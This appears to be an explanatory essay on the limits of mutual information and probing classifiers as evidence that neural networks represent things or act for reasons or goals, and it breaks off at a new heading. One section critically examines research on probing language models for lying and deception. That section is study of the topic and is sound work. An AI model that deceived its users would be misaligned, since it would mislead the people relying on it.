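# Can information measures show that a learned system acts for reasons or goals?

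## What the measures say and what a claim about reasons or goals says

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory (the mathematical study of communication), measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, seeing smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is a fire. Researchers use mutual information in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. These networks are programs made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths come from training on examples. Mutual information helps researchers measure how much a network's internal activity depends on the text, picture or game position it is processing.

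Researchers who find such a dependence sometimes describe it in mental terms, saying that the network represents the board, knows that a sentence is false, or is trying to win. Some of these descriptions may well be correct. But a figure in bits describes how two things vary together, whereas a claim that a system acted for a reason or towards a goal is about why it did something. Other claims lie between these two, and researchers can easily gather evidence for one claim and report another.

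### A mouse and four directions

A small neural network controls a simulated mouse in the middle of an open floor. On each trial, a piece of cheese lies north, east, south or west of the mouse, each with probability 1/4. The network receives scent readings and outputs one of four moves, and the mouse always moves towards the cheese.

Before anyone looks, the position of the cheese is uncertain, and entropy puts a number on that uncertainty. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it for a variable X whose possible values have probabilities p₁ to pₙ. In an equivalent form, the definition is:

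H(X) = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Four equally likely positions give 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are indeed enough to find the cheese. If the cheese always lay north, the entropy would be 0. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats; 1 bit is 0.693 nats.)

The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference that the knowledge makes:

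I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Anyone who sees the mouse move north knows that the cheese is north, so H(cheese|move) is 0 and I(cheese; move) is 2 bits. This is the maximum, because the information learnt is at most the initial uncertainty (*The Information Complexity of Decision Trees*, 2026).

If the mouse runs to the cheese on nine trials in ten and directly away on the tenth, an observer who sees it go north should give a probability of 0.9 that the cheese is north and 0.1 that it is south. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information falls to 1.53 bits. It is also 1.53 bits if the mouse runs away nine times in ten, because an observer who has learnt the habit can infer where the cheese is equally well. If the mouse always runs away, the mutual information is the full 2 bits. Shannon gave a related warning against counting correct answers. A line that carries 1,000 binary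 digits a second and flips one in a hundred transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver cannot tell which digits are wrong. A line that flips half of them transmits no information, although half the digits arrive correct by chance.

The measure is also symmetric. H(move) − H(move|cheese) is 2 bits too, and in general I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X). *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) states that mutual information "has no directionality". Yet the cheese draws the mouse, not the reverse, and if something in the mouse's network is about the cheese, that does not make the cheese about the network. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) concedes that this symmetry would be a problem for anyone who held that to represent something is only to carry information about it.

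The figure also depends on which cases the experimenter samples. Suppose the cheese lies north on half the trials, east on a quarter, and south and west on an eighth each. Shannon used these probabilities in an example of a four-letter source, whose entropy is 1.75 bits. The mutual information between cheese and move is then also 1.75 bits. If the cheese is always north, the mutual information is 0, though the mouse has the same network and the same ability. To get a figure for a communication channel by itself, Shannon had to take the maximum over all possible sources, which he called the channel's capacity. A mutual information reported for a network therefore describes the network together with a set of inputs.

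Often a third variable is in play, and then the useful quantity is conditional mutual information, which *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes as the information X and Y share given that we know Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Now a lamp hangs over the floor and is on for a random half of the trials. The mouse runs to the cheese when the lamp is on and directly away from it when the lamp is off. Someone who cannot see the lamp learns from a move north only that the cheese is north or south, so I(cheese; move) is 1 bit. Someone who can see the lamp learns the exact position, so I(cheese; move | lamp) is 2 bits. Conditioning on a third variable raises the information here, but it can also lower it to zero. If a group of units in the network registers the direction of the cheese without error, then I(cheese; move | those units) is 0, because someone who observes the units can learn nothing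 more about the cheese from the move. This would be true whatever the mouse did, so the zero does not show that the units produce the move.

### What Shannon set aside

This arithmetic doesn't depend on cheese being food. If we replaced the cheese with a coloured card of no use to any mouse and trained the network to steer towards the card, we would get the same 2 bits. Shannon built the theory this way on purpose. Messages often have meaning, he wrote, but the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The actual message is one of a set of possible messages, and the engineer has to build equipment that can handle any of them. Warren Weaver (1949), in his introduction to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the book version of Shannon's paper, concluded that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount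 of information.

Weaver added that the engineering side might still bear on questions of meaning. That seems right, because a state with no statistical dependence on the cheese would be a poor candidate for a state about the cheese. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, distinguish syntactic from semantic information. Syntactic information is the statistical dependence that Shannon's theory measures, whatever it may mean to anyone. Semantic information is information that is significant to the system that carries it, and theories differ on what makes it significant. On their own theory, a system must have some syntactic information to have any semantic information, but it can have a lot of syntactic information that is meaningless to it.

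### States, probes and content

An internal state of a network is the pattern of activations, the numbers its units output, at a given layer and step. To find out what information a state carries, researchers commonly train a probe, a second, much smaller model that predicts some property from the state, such as the direction of the cheese or the part of speech of a word. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between the state and the property, though the quality of the estimate depends on the probe and the data.

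People in machine learning call almost any internal state a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as engineering language, where the word means an internal encoding that a model can operate on. Philosophers also require a representation to have content, meaning that it is about something or presents something as being the case. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle, the pattern inside the network, from the content, the external condition that the pattern stands for. They object that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both.

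A state that has content can be wrong. Suppose an experimenter hides the cheese in the south and sprays cheese scent in the north. The network goes into the state that normally accompanies cheese in the north, and the mouse runs north. If the content of that state is "cheese to the north", then the state is false on this trial, which philosophers call misrepresentation. Mutual information has no counterpart to misrepresentation, because it is an average over trials and nothing in its definition marks one trial as a mistake. This is why the mouse that is usually right and the mouse that is usually wrong had equal mutual information. An older and stricter notion of information, due to the philosopher Fred Dretske, does not allow for error either. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that carrying information is factive for Dretske, meaning that a signal carries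 the information that the cheese is north only if the cheese is north.

Many philosophers use the idea of function, meaning what a part is for, to explain how a state can be wrong. A heart is for pumping blood, even when it has stopped. If the mouse's state is for registering where the cheese is, then it failed to perform its function on the sprayed trial. Theories differ on what gives a part its function.

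### Five claims

Take one internal state of the mouse's network and one move to the north. Someone who reports on them might be making any of these claims:

1. The state carries information about a variable, here the position of the cheese.
2. The output depends causally on the state.
3. The system uses the state as information about that variable, so that the state has content and can be wrong.
4. The system produced the output because of that content, which makes the content a reason.
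5. The system produced the output because it tends to bring about some outcome, which makes that outcome a goal.

Measurement alone can establish claim 1. Researchers need to show that the state and the variable are dependent on trials not used to train the probe, over a range of inputs that they describe. The claim is weak, because nearly everything carries information about many other things. In Yetman's example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but nobody exploits the information about the ink when using the map to find a station.

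Testing Claim 2 requires an intervention, a change the researcher makes from outside. The researcher leaves the cheese in the north, overwrites the state with the pattern that usually goes with cheese in the south, and sees where the mouse goes. No amount of passive recording can replace this step, because the network could contain a spare group of units that copies the scent direction but connects to nothing further on. The copy would share 2 bits with the cheese and 2 bits with the move, but the mouse would behave the same without it.

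Even a large causal effect does not show what the state contributes. Switching off units that keep the whole network active would also stop the mouse, but we would learn nothing about cheese from that. Yetman cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine-learning researchers call essentially any causal step between input and output a representation, which makes the word nearly empty. Claims 1 and 2 together are not enough either. The Toronto map carries information about the streets and can have an effect by soaking up spilled milk, but that effect has nothing to do with what the map shows.

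Claim 3 requires the later part of the system that uses the state, which philosophers call the state's consumer, to respond in ways that suit the supposed content. With the "south" pattern in place, the mouse should go south, go around a wall that blocks the southern route, and search the southern side when the scent has faded. The case for claim 3 gets stronger with each additional task in which an intervention's effect makes sense given that content.

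Philosophers have tried to turn this into a checklist for language models, the networks that produce text by predicting the next word. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature (behaviour that survives small changes in the surroundings), and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

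Yetman leaves out Harding's criterion of misrepresentation because a map's accuracy does not by itself explain whether a driver using it succeeds or fails. That also depends on what the rest of the system does with the map. A driver who keeps to Toronto's highways does as well with a map that is right only about the highways as with a perfect map, while a driver who lines up a perfect map the wrong way round will get lost every time. This is a good argument against using failure rates to test for representation, but a much weaker one against the idea that a state with content can be false. Yetman describes the highway map as incorrect about the rest of the city, and only something with content can be incorrect. The wording of Claim 3 above follows Harding on this point.

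Claim 4 is about one output on one occasion. Suppose the state has the content "cheese to the north", but the mouse moves north because a loud bang in the south triggered a reflex. The content then fits the move but did not produce it. To support claim 4, a researcher has to change the content on that occasion, hold the rival causes fixed, and find that the move changes to match. The researcher should also check that the change in the move is not due to some other property of the overwritten pattern, such as its strength.

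The word "because" is puzzling here. Activations affect other activations, but it is hard to see how a content could affect anything. Similarly, Yetman says that information is not a substance and has no causal role of its own. One solution is to read claim 4 as saying that the pattern causes the move, and that the rest of the network came to respond to the pattern in that way because the pattern correlates with cheese being in the north. On this reading, recordings and interventions on the finished network supply only part of the evidence, and the rest lies in how the network came to be wired as it is. A claim about reasons also usually assumes some claim about goals, because cheese in the north is a reason to go north for a mouse that seeks cheese, but a reason to go south for a mouse that avoids it.

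Evidence for claim 5 has to concern outcomes. A researcher can block the direct path, or move the cheese while the mouse is on its way, and see whether the mouse adjusts its behaviour so that it still reaches the cheese. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A single explanation in terms of the squirrel's goal and its grasp of the layout covers every route, while an account in terms of nerves and muscles would need a separate explanation for each one. The researcher must also separate outcomes that normally occur together. If the cheese always sits on a warm tile, the mouse may be heading for the warmth, and only trials with the cheese on one tile and the warmth under another can show which it is pursuing.

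High mutual information does not help with this, as the example of the fleeing mouse showed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give a similar example, an imaginary mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and then swims away from it. They also ask whose goal is at issue. Economists and statisticians often assign a system an objective, such as utility or low prediction error, and then count information as meaningful if it helps to achieve that objective. Kolchinsky and Wolpert find this useful, but they object that the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system. An observer can score a thermostat, a rock or the fleeing mouse against any objective, but the score cannot establish that the outcome explains the behaviour, which Claim 5 requires.

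### Two senses of "selected"

An outcome can explain behaviour in two different ways, and the word "selected" covers both. A system can select an output at run time by picking it over others, or training can select a mechanism by keeping the one that yields such outputs and discarding or altering the alternatives. Biologists use the word in a sense close to the second. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, a frog snaps at small black spots because, in the evolutionary past, such spots were associated with flies, and frogs that ate flies did well. Landau and Keren, following Shea, argue that learning can do for a network what evolution did for the frog, by stabilising internal states that reliably guide successful behaviour.

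Two versions of the mouse show that a system can fit one sense without fitting another. In the first version, the controller is a table with four entries, one of which is "scent north: go north". A trainer tried thousands of random tables and kept this one because it got the mouse to the cheese. The outcome explains why the table is there, but during a trial the controller just looks up one entry, without comparing anything. In the second version, the controller is a planner that a programmer wrote by hand. On each trial, it predicts where each of the four moves would end and picks the one that ends at the cheese, so it selects by outcome at run time without any training.

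Both mice give 2 bits. More generally, Yetman notes that a look-up table can reproduce any finite function that a system with representations computes, so an observer cannot distinguish the planner from the table by their behaviour over a fixed set of inputs. Evidence for selection in training has to come from the training history: what the trainer rewarded, which alternatives dropped out, and what a second round of training with a different reward would have kept. Evidence for selection at run time has to come from inside the system during a trial. If an experimenter alters the planner's prediction for the move north so that the move seems to end at a wall, the planner should choose differently, whereas the table contains no prediction to alter.

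"It went north because that gets it the cheese" is therefore true of the table in one sense and false in the other. Someone who takes the sentence in the run-time sense will expect the mouse to find a way round a new obstacle, but nothing in the table supports that expectation.

### A probe for lies

Williams and colleagues discuss a paper whose title went well beyond what was measured. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell presented evidence that probes could recover the truth value of input sentences from the internal activations of a large language model (LLM). They described this as extracting the model's internal belief and titled the paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

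The finding supports claim 1, that the activations carry information about whether a sentence is true. The title requires much stronger claims. On the standard philosophical view, as Williams and colleagues describe it, lying is asserting something one does not believe. A model that lies must therefore have a state that works as a belief, which is at least claim 3, and must assert something that contradicts it. Deception requires an intention to give somebody a false belief, which is a version of claim 5 with the listener's false belief as the outcome. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes also produce false sentences without any lie, and a probe that separates true sentences from false ones could give the same reading for these as for lies.

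As Williams and colleagues report, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found problems with how existing probes generalised, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to drive behaviour appropriate to its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the generalisation problems, and intervened on the activations to test whether they affected the model's outputs in the appropriate way. This work is evidence for claim 2 and partly supports claim 3, but it does not bear on whether any model aimed to mislead anyone.

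A defender of the title could adopt a weaker definition, under which a model is deceptive whenever its answers persistently mislead users in predictable ways, whatever goes on inside it. Williams and colleagues find this definition tempting, but they observe that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internal states depends on the richer notion. Under the weaker definition, a record of the model's answers and their effect on users would be enough to show whether the model is deceptive, without the probe.

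## Measuring how much an internal state says about something

Claim 1 is that an internal state carries information about some variable. We could compute the mouse's 2 bits by hand because we knew every probability. In a real network, the state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, nobody knows how those numbers are distributed, and the same list may never occur twice. So researchers train a probe and use its errors to calculate the minimum information the state must carry.

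### From a probe's loss to a number of bits

Let R be the state and T the property. The mutual information is H(T) − H(T|R). The researcher can easily set H(T) by choosing a dataset in which the property holds half the time. H(T|R) is harder to find because it depends on p(t|r), the true probability of each answer given each state. A probe estimates this probability as q(t|r). The probe is trained to reduce its cross-entropy, which is the average of log₂(1/q) for the correct answer.

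Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

probe's cross-entropy = H(T|R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence is the number of extra bits that someone pays, on average, for relying on the probabilities q when the true ones are p. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(T|R). Putting the larger quantity in place of the smaller gives a lower bound:

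I(R;T) ≥ H(T) − probe's cross-entropy

If a yes/no property holds for half the examples, H(T) is 1 bit. Suppose a probe has a loss of 0.3 bits on examples it did not train on, which is about the loss it would have if it always gave the correct answer a probability of 0.81. The state then carries at least 0.7 bits about the property, subject to sampling error in the test set. Software often reports the loss in nats. A loss of 0.3 nats is 0.43 bits, so the lower bound would be only 0.57 bits.

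The state may lack the missing 0.3 bits, or it may contain them in a form that this probe failed to pick up. The bound doesn't show which is true, but a better probe can only raise it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, however large. Researchers had commonly favoured small probes because they worried that a large one would learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the state. On the information-theoretic view, learning the task and finding the answer in the state are not distinct, because a probe that receives only the state can predict only from what the state contains.

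They tried this on multilingual BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the rest of the sentence. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors carried at least 3.38 bits. Vectors from fastText, which are the same for a word in every sentence, left only 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so context added an estimated 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no higher than the one for fastText. In theory, BERT's vectors carry at least as much information as fastText's, since they also determine which word they stand for. But probes trained on limited data fall short by different amounts, and the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound.

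### Processing cannot add information

The same paper has a more damaging argument. A network computes its state from its input, so anyone who holds the input S can compute the state R too, and can predict from S whatever they could have predicted from R. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(R;T) ≤ I(S;T)

If the computation is invertible, meaning the state determines the input, the argument also applies in reverse, so the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. This is a mild assumption, because even vectors drawn at random from a continuous space have zero probability of coinciding. Given this, BERT's states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences themselves.

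This argument does not depend on training. A network with random weights is also almost always invertible if its units respond to their inputs in a strictly increasing way. Its states then have the same mutual information with part of speech, sentiment, or anything else as the states of a trained network. So the true mutual information, if someone could measure it, would depend only on the sentences and their properties, and would not show what the network had learnt.

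*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) draws a different conclusion from the same mathematics, which is that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information ignores how hard it is to break the code. Yet the decrypted version is more useful. Hewitt and colleagues' reading seems better, since Pimentel and colleagues themselves end by asking for a measure of "ease of extraction".

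Real probes are imperfect, so trained and untrained networks get different scores, but the gap can be small. In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used linear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes did much better than chance on every layer of the trained network, but on no layer were their scores statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers showed a distinguishable difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares trained and untrained versions of three recent language models. The untrained networks scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained ones 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. Untrained networks can score above chance because words that are similar at the input remain similar after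 random processing.

### Control tasks

A probe trained to predict each word's part of speech might score well by memorizing which tag goes with each word's vector, such as "verb" for "walk", even if the state contains nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher assigns a random tag to every word in the vocabulary, relabels the text with these tags, and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech, linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers in the state, had higher selectivity than small neural networks at similar accuracy.

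The method takes little compute and exposes oversized probes. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) advise running probes of many sizes and tracking both accuracy and selectivity. If selectivity starts to fall while accuracy still rises, the probe has become large enough to fit random labels, and its accuracy on the real task is less trustworthy.

Pimentel and colleagues reply that the ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table that assigns the most common tag to words it has not seen. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The assumption that random labels cannot be in the state is also problematic. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real one. The probe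 ranked worst by selectivity, but the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite. A state that makes words easy to tell apart also makes random word labels easy to learn, so a high control score is not due to the probe alone.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still takes high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That claim is too strong, because selectivity compares two tasks for the same network and doesn't compare that network with an untrained one. The figure also depends on what the investigator decides the random labels should preserve, which here is the identity of the word.

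*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) addresses memorising differently, with a counting argument. A thousand balanced, unpredictable yes/no labels hold 1,000 bits, so a probe whose trainable parameters can store only 100 bits cannot reproduce them all by itself. If the network's states carry no information about the labels, the probe's accuracy must approach chance as the number of examples grows. This rules out memorising by a small probe. But real labels usually follow from the input by some rule, and if the rule is short, a small probe might apply it to states that merely preserve the input.

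### Counting the cost of learning

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both how well a probe predicts a property from a network's states and how much effort that takes. A hypothetical sender and receiver both have the states, but only the sender has the property's labels, which it transmits in blocks. The first block takes log₂ C bits per label, where C is the number of possible labels. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far, and its predictions let the sender encode the next block in fewer bits. The total number of bits is the online code length, and a lower total means that the property is easier to learn from the states.

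For example, take 1,000 balanced yes/no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe's loss on the later blocks is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 bits per label, they take 60, 80 and 180 bits, for a total of 420. If a probe on another network's states reaches the same final loss but learns more slowly, with losses of 0.95 and 0.8 on the second and third blocks, the total is 535 bits, a difference that the final loss alone would not show.

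Researchers can also use a variational code, which penalizes the probe's complexity according to how far its parameters move from a prior distribution. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Blier and Ollivier found that variational codes often give loose bounds and online codes much tighter ones. Voita and Titov present description length as having an advantage over selectivity because it does not require the researcher to tune the probe. But as Hewitt and colleagues point out, someone still has to pick the family of probes to train, and penalizing complexity has much the same effect as restricting that family.

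### Usable information and conditional probing

A more direct way to capture ease of extraction is to fix in advance what kind of probe may do the extracting. Xu and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(T|R) be the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when it receives the state:

H_V(T|R) = lowest value, over f in V, of the average of log₂(1/f(T|R))

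H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy that the family can reach without the state. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Suppose a state has two units, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they agree. Mutual information is 1 bit, because the two values determine whether they agree. A linear probe extracts 0 bits, because no weighted sum of the two values does better than guessing. If the next layer has a unit that multiplies them, the product is +1 exactly when they agree, and a linear probe on that layer extracts the full bit. Processing has increased the usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. The formula has an arrow because the amount usable from R to T can differ from the amount usable from T to R.

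This answers the puzzle about untrained networks, since a linear probe can extract much more information from one invertible network than from another. However, the figure depends on V. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative". If V contains every possible function, usable information becomes mutual information again and the puzzle returns. Hewitt and colleagues accept this dependence and treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

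They also deal with a fault in the usual comparison with a baseline. Suppose a state contains information about a word's part of speech only where it differs from that word's usual one. Such cases are rare, so a probe on the state does worse than a probe that just receives the word, and subtracting one score from the other gives a negative number. Yet the state contributes exactly what the word lacks. Conditional probing gives one probe the baseline B together with the state, gives another only B, and compares them:

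I_V(R→T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

In ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors, the ordinary comparison gave 0.20 bits of extra part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss in the second layer was information that the word vectors already supplied. But the result depends on the investigator's choice of baseline as well as on V.

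Mutual information measures what someone who knew the true distribution could extract from a state, but nobody who trains a probe knows that distribution. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), a sequel to the 2020 paper, therefore replaces it with Bayesian mutual information, which measures how much the state improves the predictions of a learner whose prior and number of examples the investigator chooses. This measure can be negative. With very little data, the learner overfit to BERT's long vectors and predicted worse than if it had ignored them. With unlimited data, the measure approaches mutual information if the learner's prior allows for the true distribution, and usable information if it doesn't.

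### The network's own later layers

A sceptic could say that all these figures depend on the investigator's choices as much as on the network. A different control task, probe family, baseline or prior would give the same state a different number, and no number seems to be the correct one.

There is a good reply, at least where the claim concerns information that the network could use. The later layers of the network already receive the state, and they are limited in what they can compute from it. If V matches what they can compute, usable information measures what is available to them, and the choice of V is based on facts about the network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that the measure identifies which aspects of a representation downstream models can exploit. Yetman similarly uses probes to test whether the network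 can exploit information in a state, as well as whether the information is present. Linear probes are especially suitable here because a unit in the next layer typically begins by taking a weighted sum of the current layer's activations. Hewitt and colleagues also mention work by Cao and others that defines the family V through the network's own weights.

Still, a linear probe is only a rough stand-in for the later layers. Its weights are trained to predict the property, while the later layers' weights are fixed and may not use the direction the probe finds. A linear probe can also miss information that the network extracts over several layers, as it did with the two units that agree or disagree. So the reply makes the choice of V less arbitrary, but the result is about availability, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes from causal use.

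### Limits on estimation

Some researchers have tried to track how much information a layer retains about the whole input, I(S;R), during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that this quantity is useless for this purpose in a deterministic network with smooth, strictly increasing units. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. If they come from a finite dataset, it equals the entropy of the dataset for almost any weights, because arbitrarily small differences between activations still distinguish the inputs. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, for example, it is 12 bits at every layer, before and after training.

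Published curves nevertheless rose and fell because researchers had sorted activations into bins, which removed small differences. Goldfeld and colleagues show that the resulting figure measures how tightly the states cluster. Clustering is real and interesting, but the figure depends partly on the size of the bins. Their remedy is to add random noise inside the network, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. In a network that classified handwritten digits, a little noise left the number of errors at about 50, while a lot raised it to 2,200. Even with noise, their worst-case theorem required 4 billion samples in one example, and they used 4 million after checking that the estimate had stabilised.

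Computers store activations with limited precision, so every state is discrete and the information it carries has an exact value. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) finds that this value is largely uninformative at normal precision, because almost no information is lost, and then studies networks with deliberately coarse activations. The probe bound is still valid. Information about a property with a few possible values cannot exceed that property's entropy, as *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes for class labels.

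Large values of mutual information are also hard to certify from samples. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with 99% confidence for every distribution. They prove that, with a probability of at least 96%, the returned bound will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million samples, that is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples. The limit arises because a sample without repeats looks much the same whether it came from an astronomically large set or from one only moderately larger than N², which has modest entropy.

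The yes/no example avoids this problem because its H(T) is 1 bit by construction. For a property with very many possible values, such as the full content of a paragraph, the investigator also has to estimate H(T) from the sample, and no method can guarantee a large lower bound on it. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating both entropies by cross-entropy and subtracting. This gave realistic values in their experiments, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Anyone who reports that a layer carries hundreds of bits about its input should therefore state what they assumed about the distribution.

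### How researchers validate probes now

Recent studies tend to keep the simple probe and put the effort into the comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a formal test against random networks. The researcher trains the same probe on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Even a modest number of copies can be enough, since with 20 the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Randomising all the weights in the copies tests whether training mattered at all, while resetting one block of layers tests whether that block mattered.

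Control tasks have also become more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the same labels, shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This comparison is much better evidence than the raw score because it controls for position.

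When the input is text, the obvious shortcut for a probe is to rely on vocabulary. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probe with a classifier that sees only short strings of characters from the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model met test questions during training, requires a control with randomised labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions being compared. For moral content, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists several standard checks, including holding out every example that contains a given word, such as "betray", rewording the test items, and building items in which surface features no longer correlate with the moral label.

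Probes for truth show why such checks matter. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early truth probes failed even on negated sentences, so it prioritizes performance on new kinds of data over performance on data like the training set. A probe that fails on negations may still have given a valid bound in bits for the original dataset. But describing the measured property as truth is unjustified if the probe could have done equally well using another feature that correlated with truth in that dataset.

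A linear probe that finds nothing shows at most that the property is not linearly extractable at that point in the network, and with too few examples it may not show even that. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives a threshold for how strong a signal must be before a probe could detect it. A study's failure to find a signal is little reason to think that the information is absent unless the study could have detected a signal of the size in question.

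## Why a high measurement does not settle what a state is about

Suppose a researcher has followed all of this advice. The probe beats its controls, untrained networks score far lower, and everyone agrees that a state in the mouse's network carries 2 bits about the position of the cheese. This establishes claim 1 but not claim 3, that the state is about the cheese and can be wrong about it. A state can carry the bits without having that content, and a mouse can behave well when the measured information is zero.

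### The clockwise mouse

Suppose a mouse always moves 90 degrees clockwise from the direction of the cheese. It goes east when the cheese is north, south when the cheese is east, and so on, so it never gets any cheese. As with the mouse that always runs away, we can still work out the cheese's exact position from the mouse's move, so I(cheese; move) is 2 bits.

The formula for mutual information contains only probabilities, and these stay the same if we swap the names of the moves. There are 24 ways to pair the four positions of the cheese with four different moves. All 24 give 2 bits, but only one always gets the mouse to the cheese, and nine never do.

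There are also two ways to build the clockwise mouse. In one version, the nose works normally but the legs are a quarter turn out. In the other, the legs work normally but the nose is a quarter turn out, so the state that sends the mouse north occurs when the cheese is west. In both versions, the state shares 2 bits with the cheese and 2 bits with the move. These measurements therefore cannot show whether the first mouse has a true state and responds to it wrongly, while the second has a false state and responds to it correctly. To decide that, we would need to know something else, such as what the nose and legs are for.

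### A world that never changes

If the cheese is in the north on every trial, I(cheese; move) is 0. A mouse that always goes north then never fails, whether it has a working nose and would follow the cheese anywhere, or has no nose and can only go north.

A measurement of zero therefore does not refute claim 3, just as a measurement of 2 bits does not establish it. For example, if every text in a test set is in English, no state of a language model carries information about the text's language over that test set, even if the model uses one of its states to track the language. A researcher can fix this particular problem by varying the property. When the cheese's position varies among all four places, the measurement is 2 bits again for the mouse with a nose and still 0 for the mouse without one.

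### Too many correlates

Suppose that cheese always smells and is always yellow. A state with 2 bits about the position of the cheese also has 2 bits about the source of the smell and 2 bits about the position of the yellow patch. The list could go on indefinitely. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, point out that activity in the eye's light-sensitive cells raises the probability that light is striking the retina, but also that it is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open.

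Separating the correlates can distinguish the scent from the cheese, but the state then carries more information about the scent. Suppose that on one trial in ten a draught carries the scent to the side opposite the cheese, and that the mouse's state follows the scent without error. The state then has 2 bits about the direction of the scent but only 1.53 bits about the position of the cheese. More generally, if the cheese affects the state only through the scent, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the state carries at least as much information about the scent as about the cheese. Similarly, it carries at least as much information about the activity of the sensors as about the scent. Yet when people say that an animal or a network represents something, they usually mean something in the world outside.

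### Smoke is not about fire

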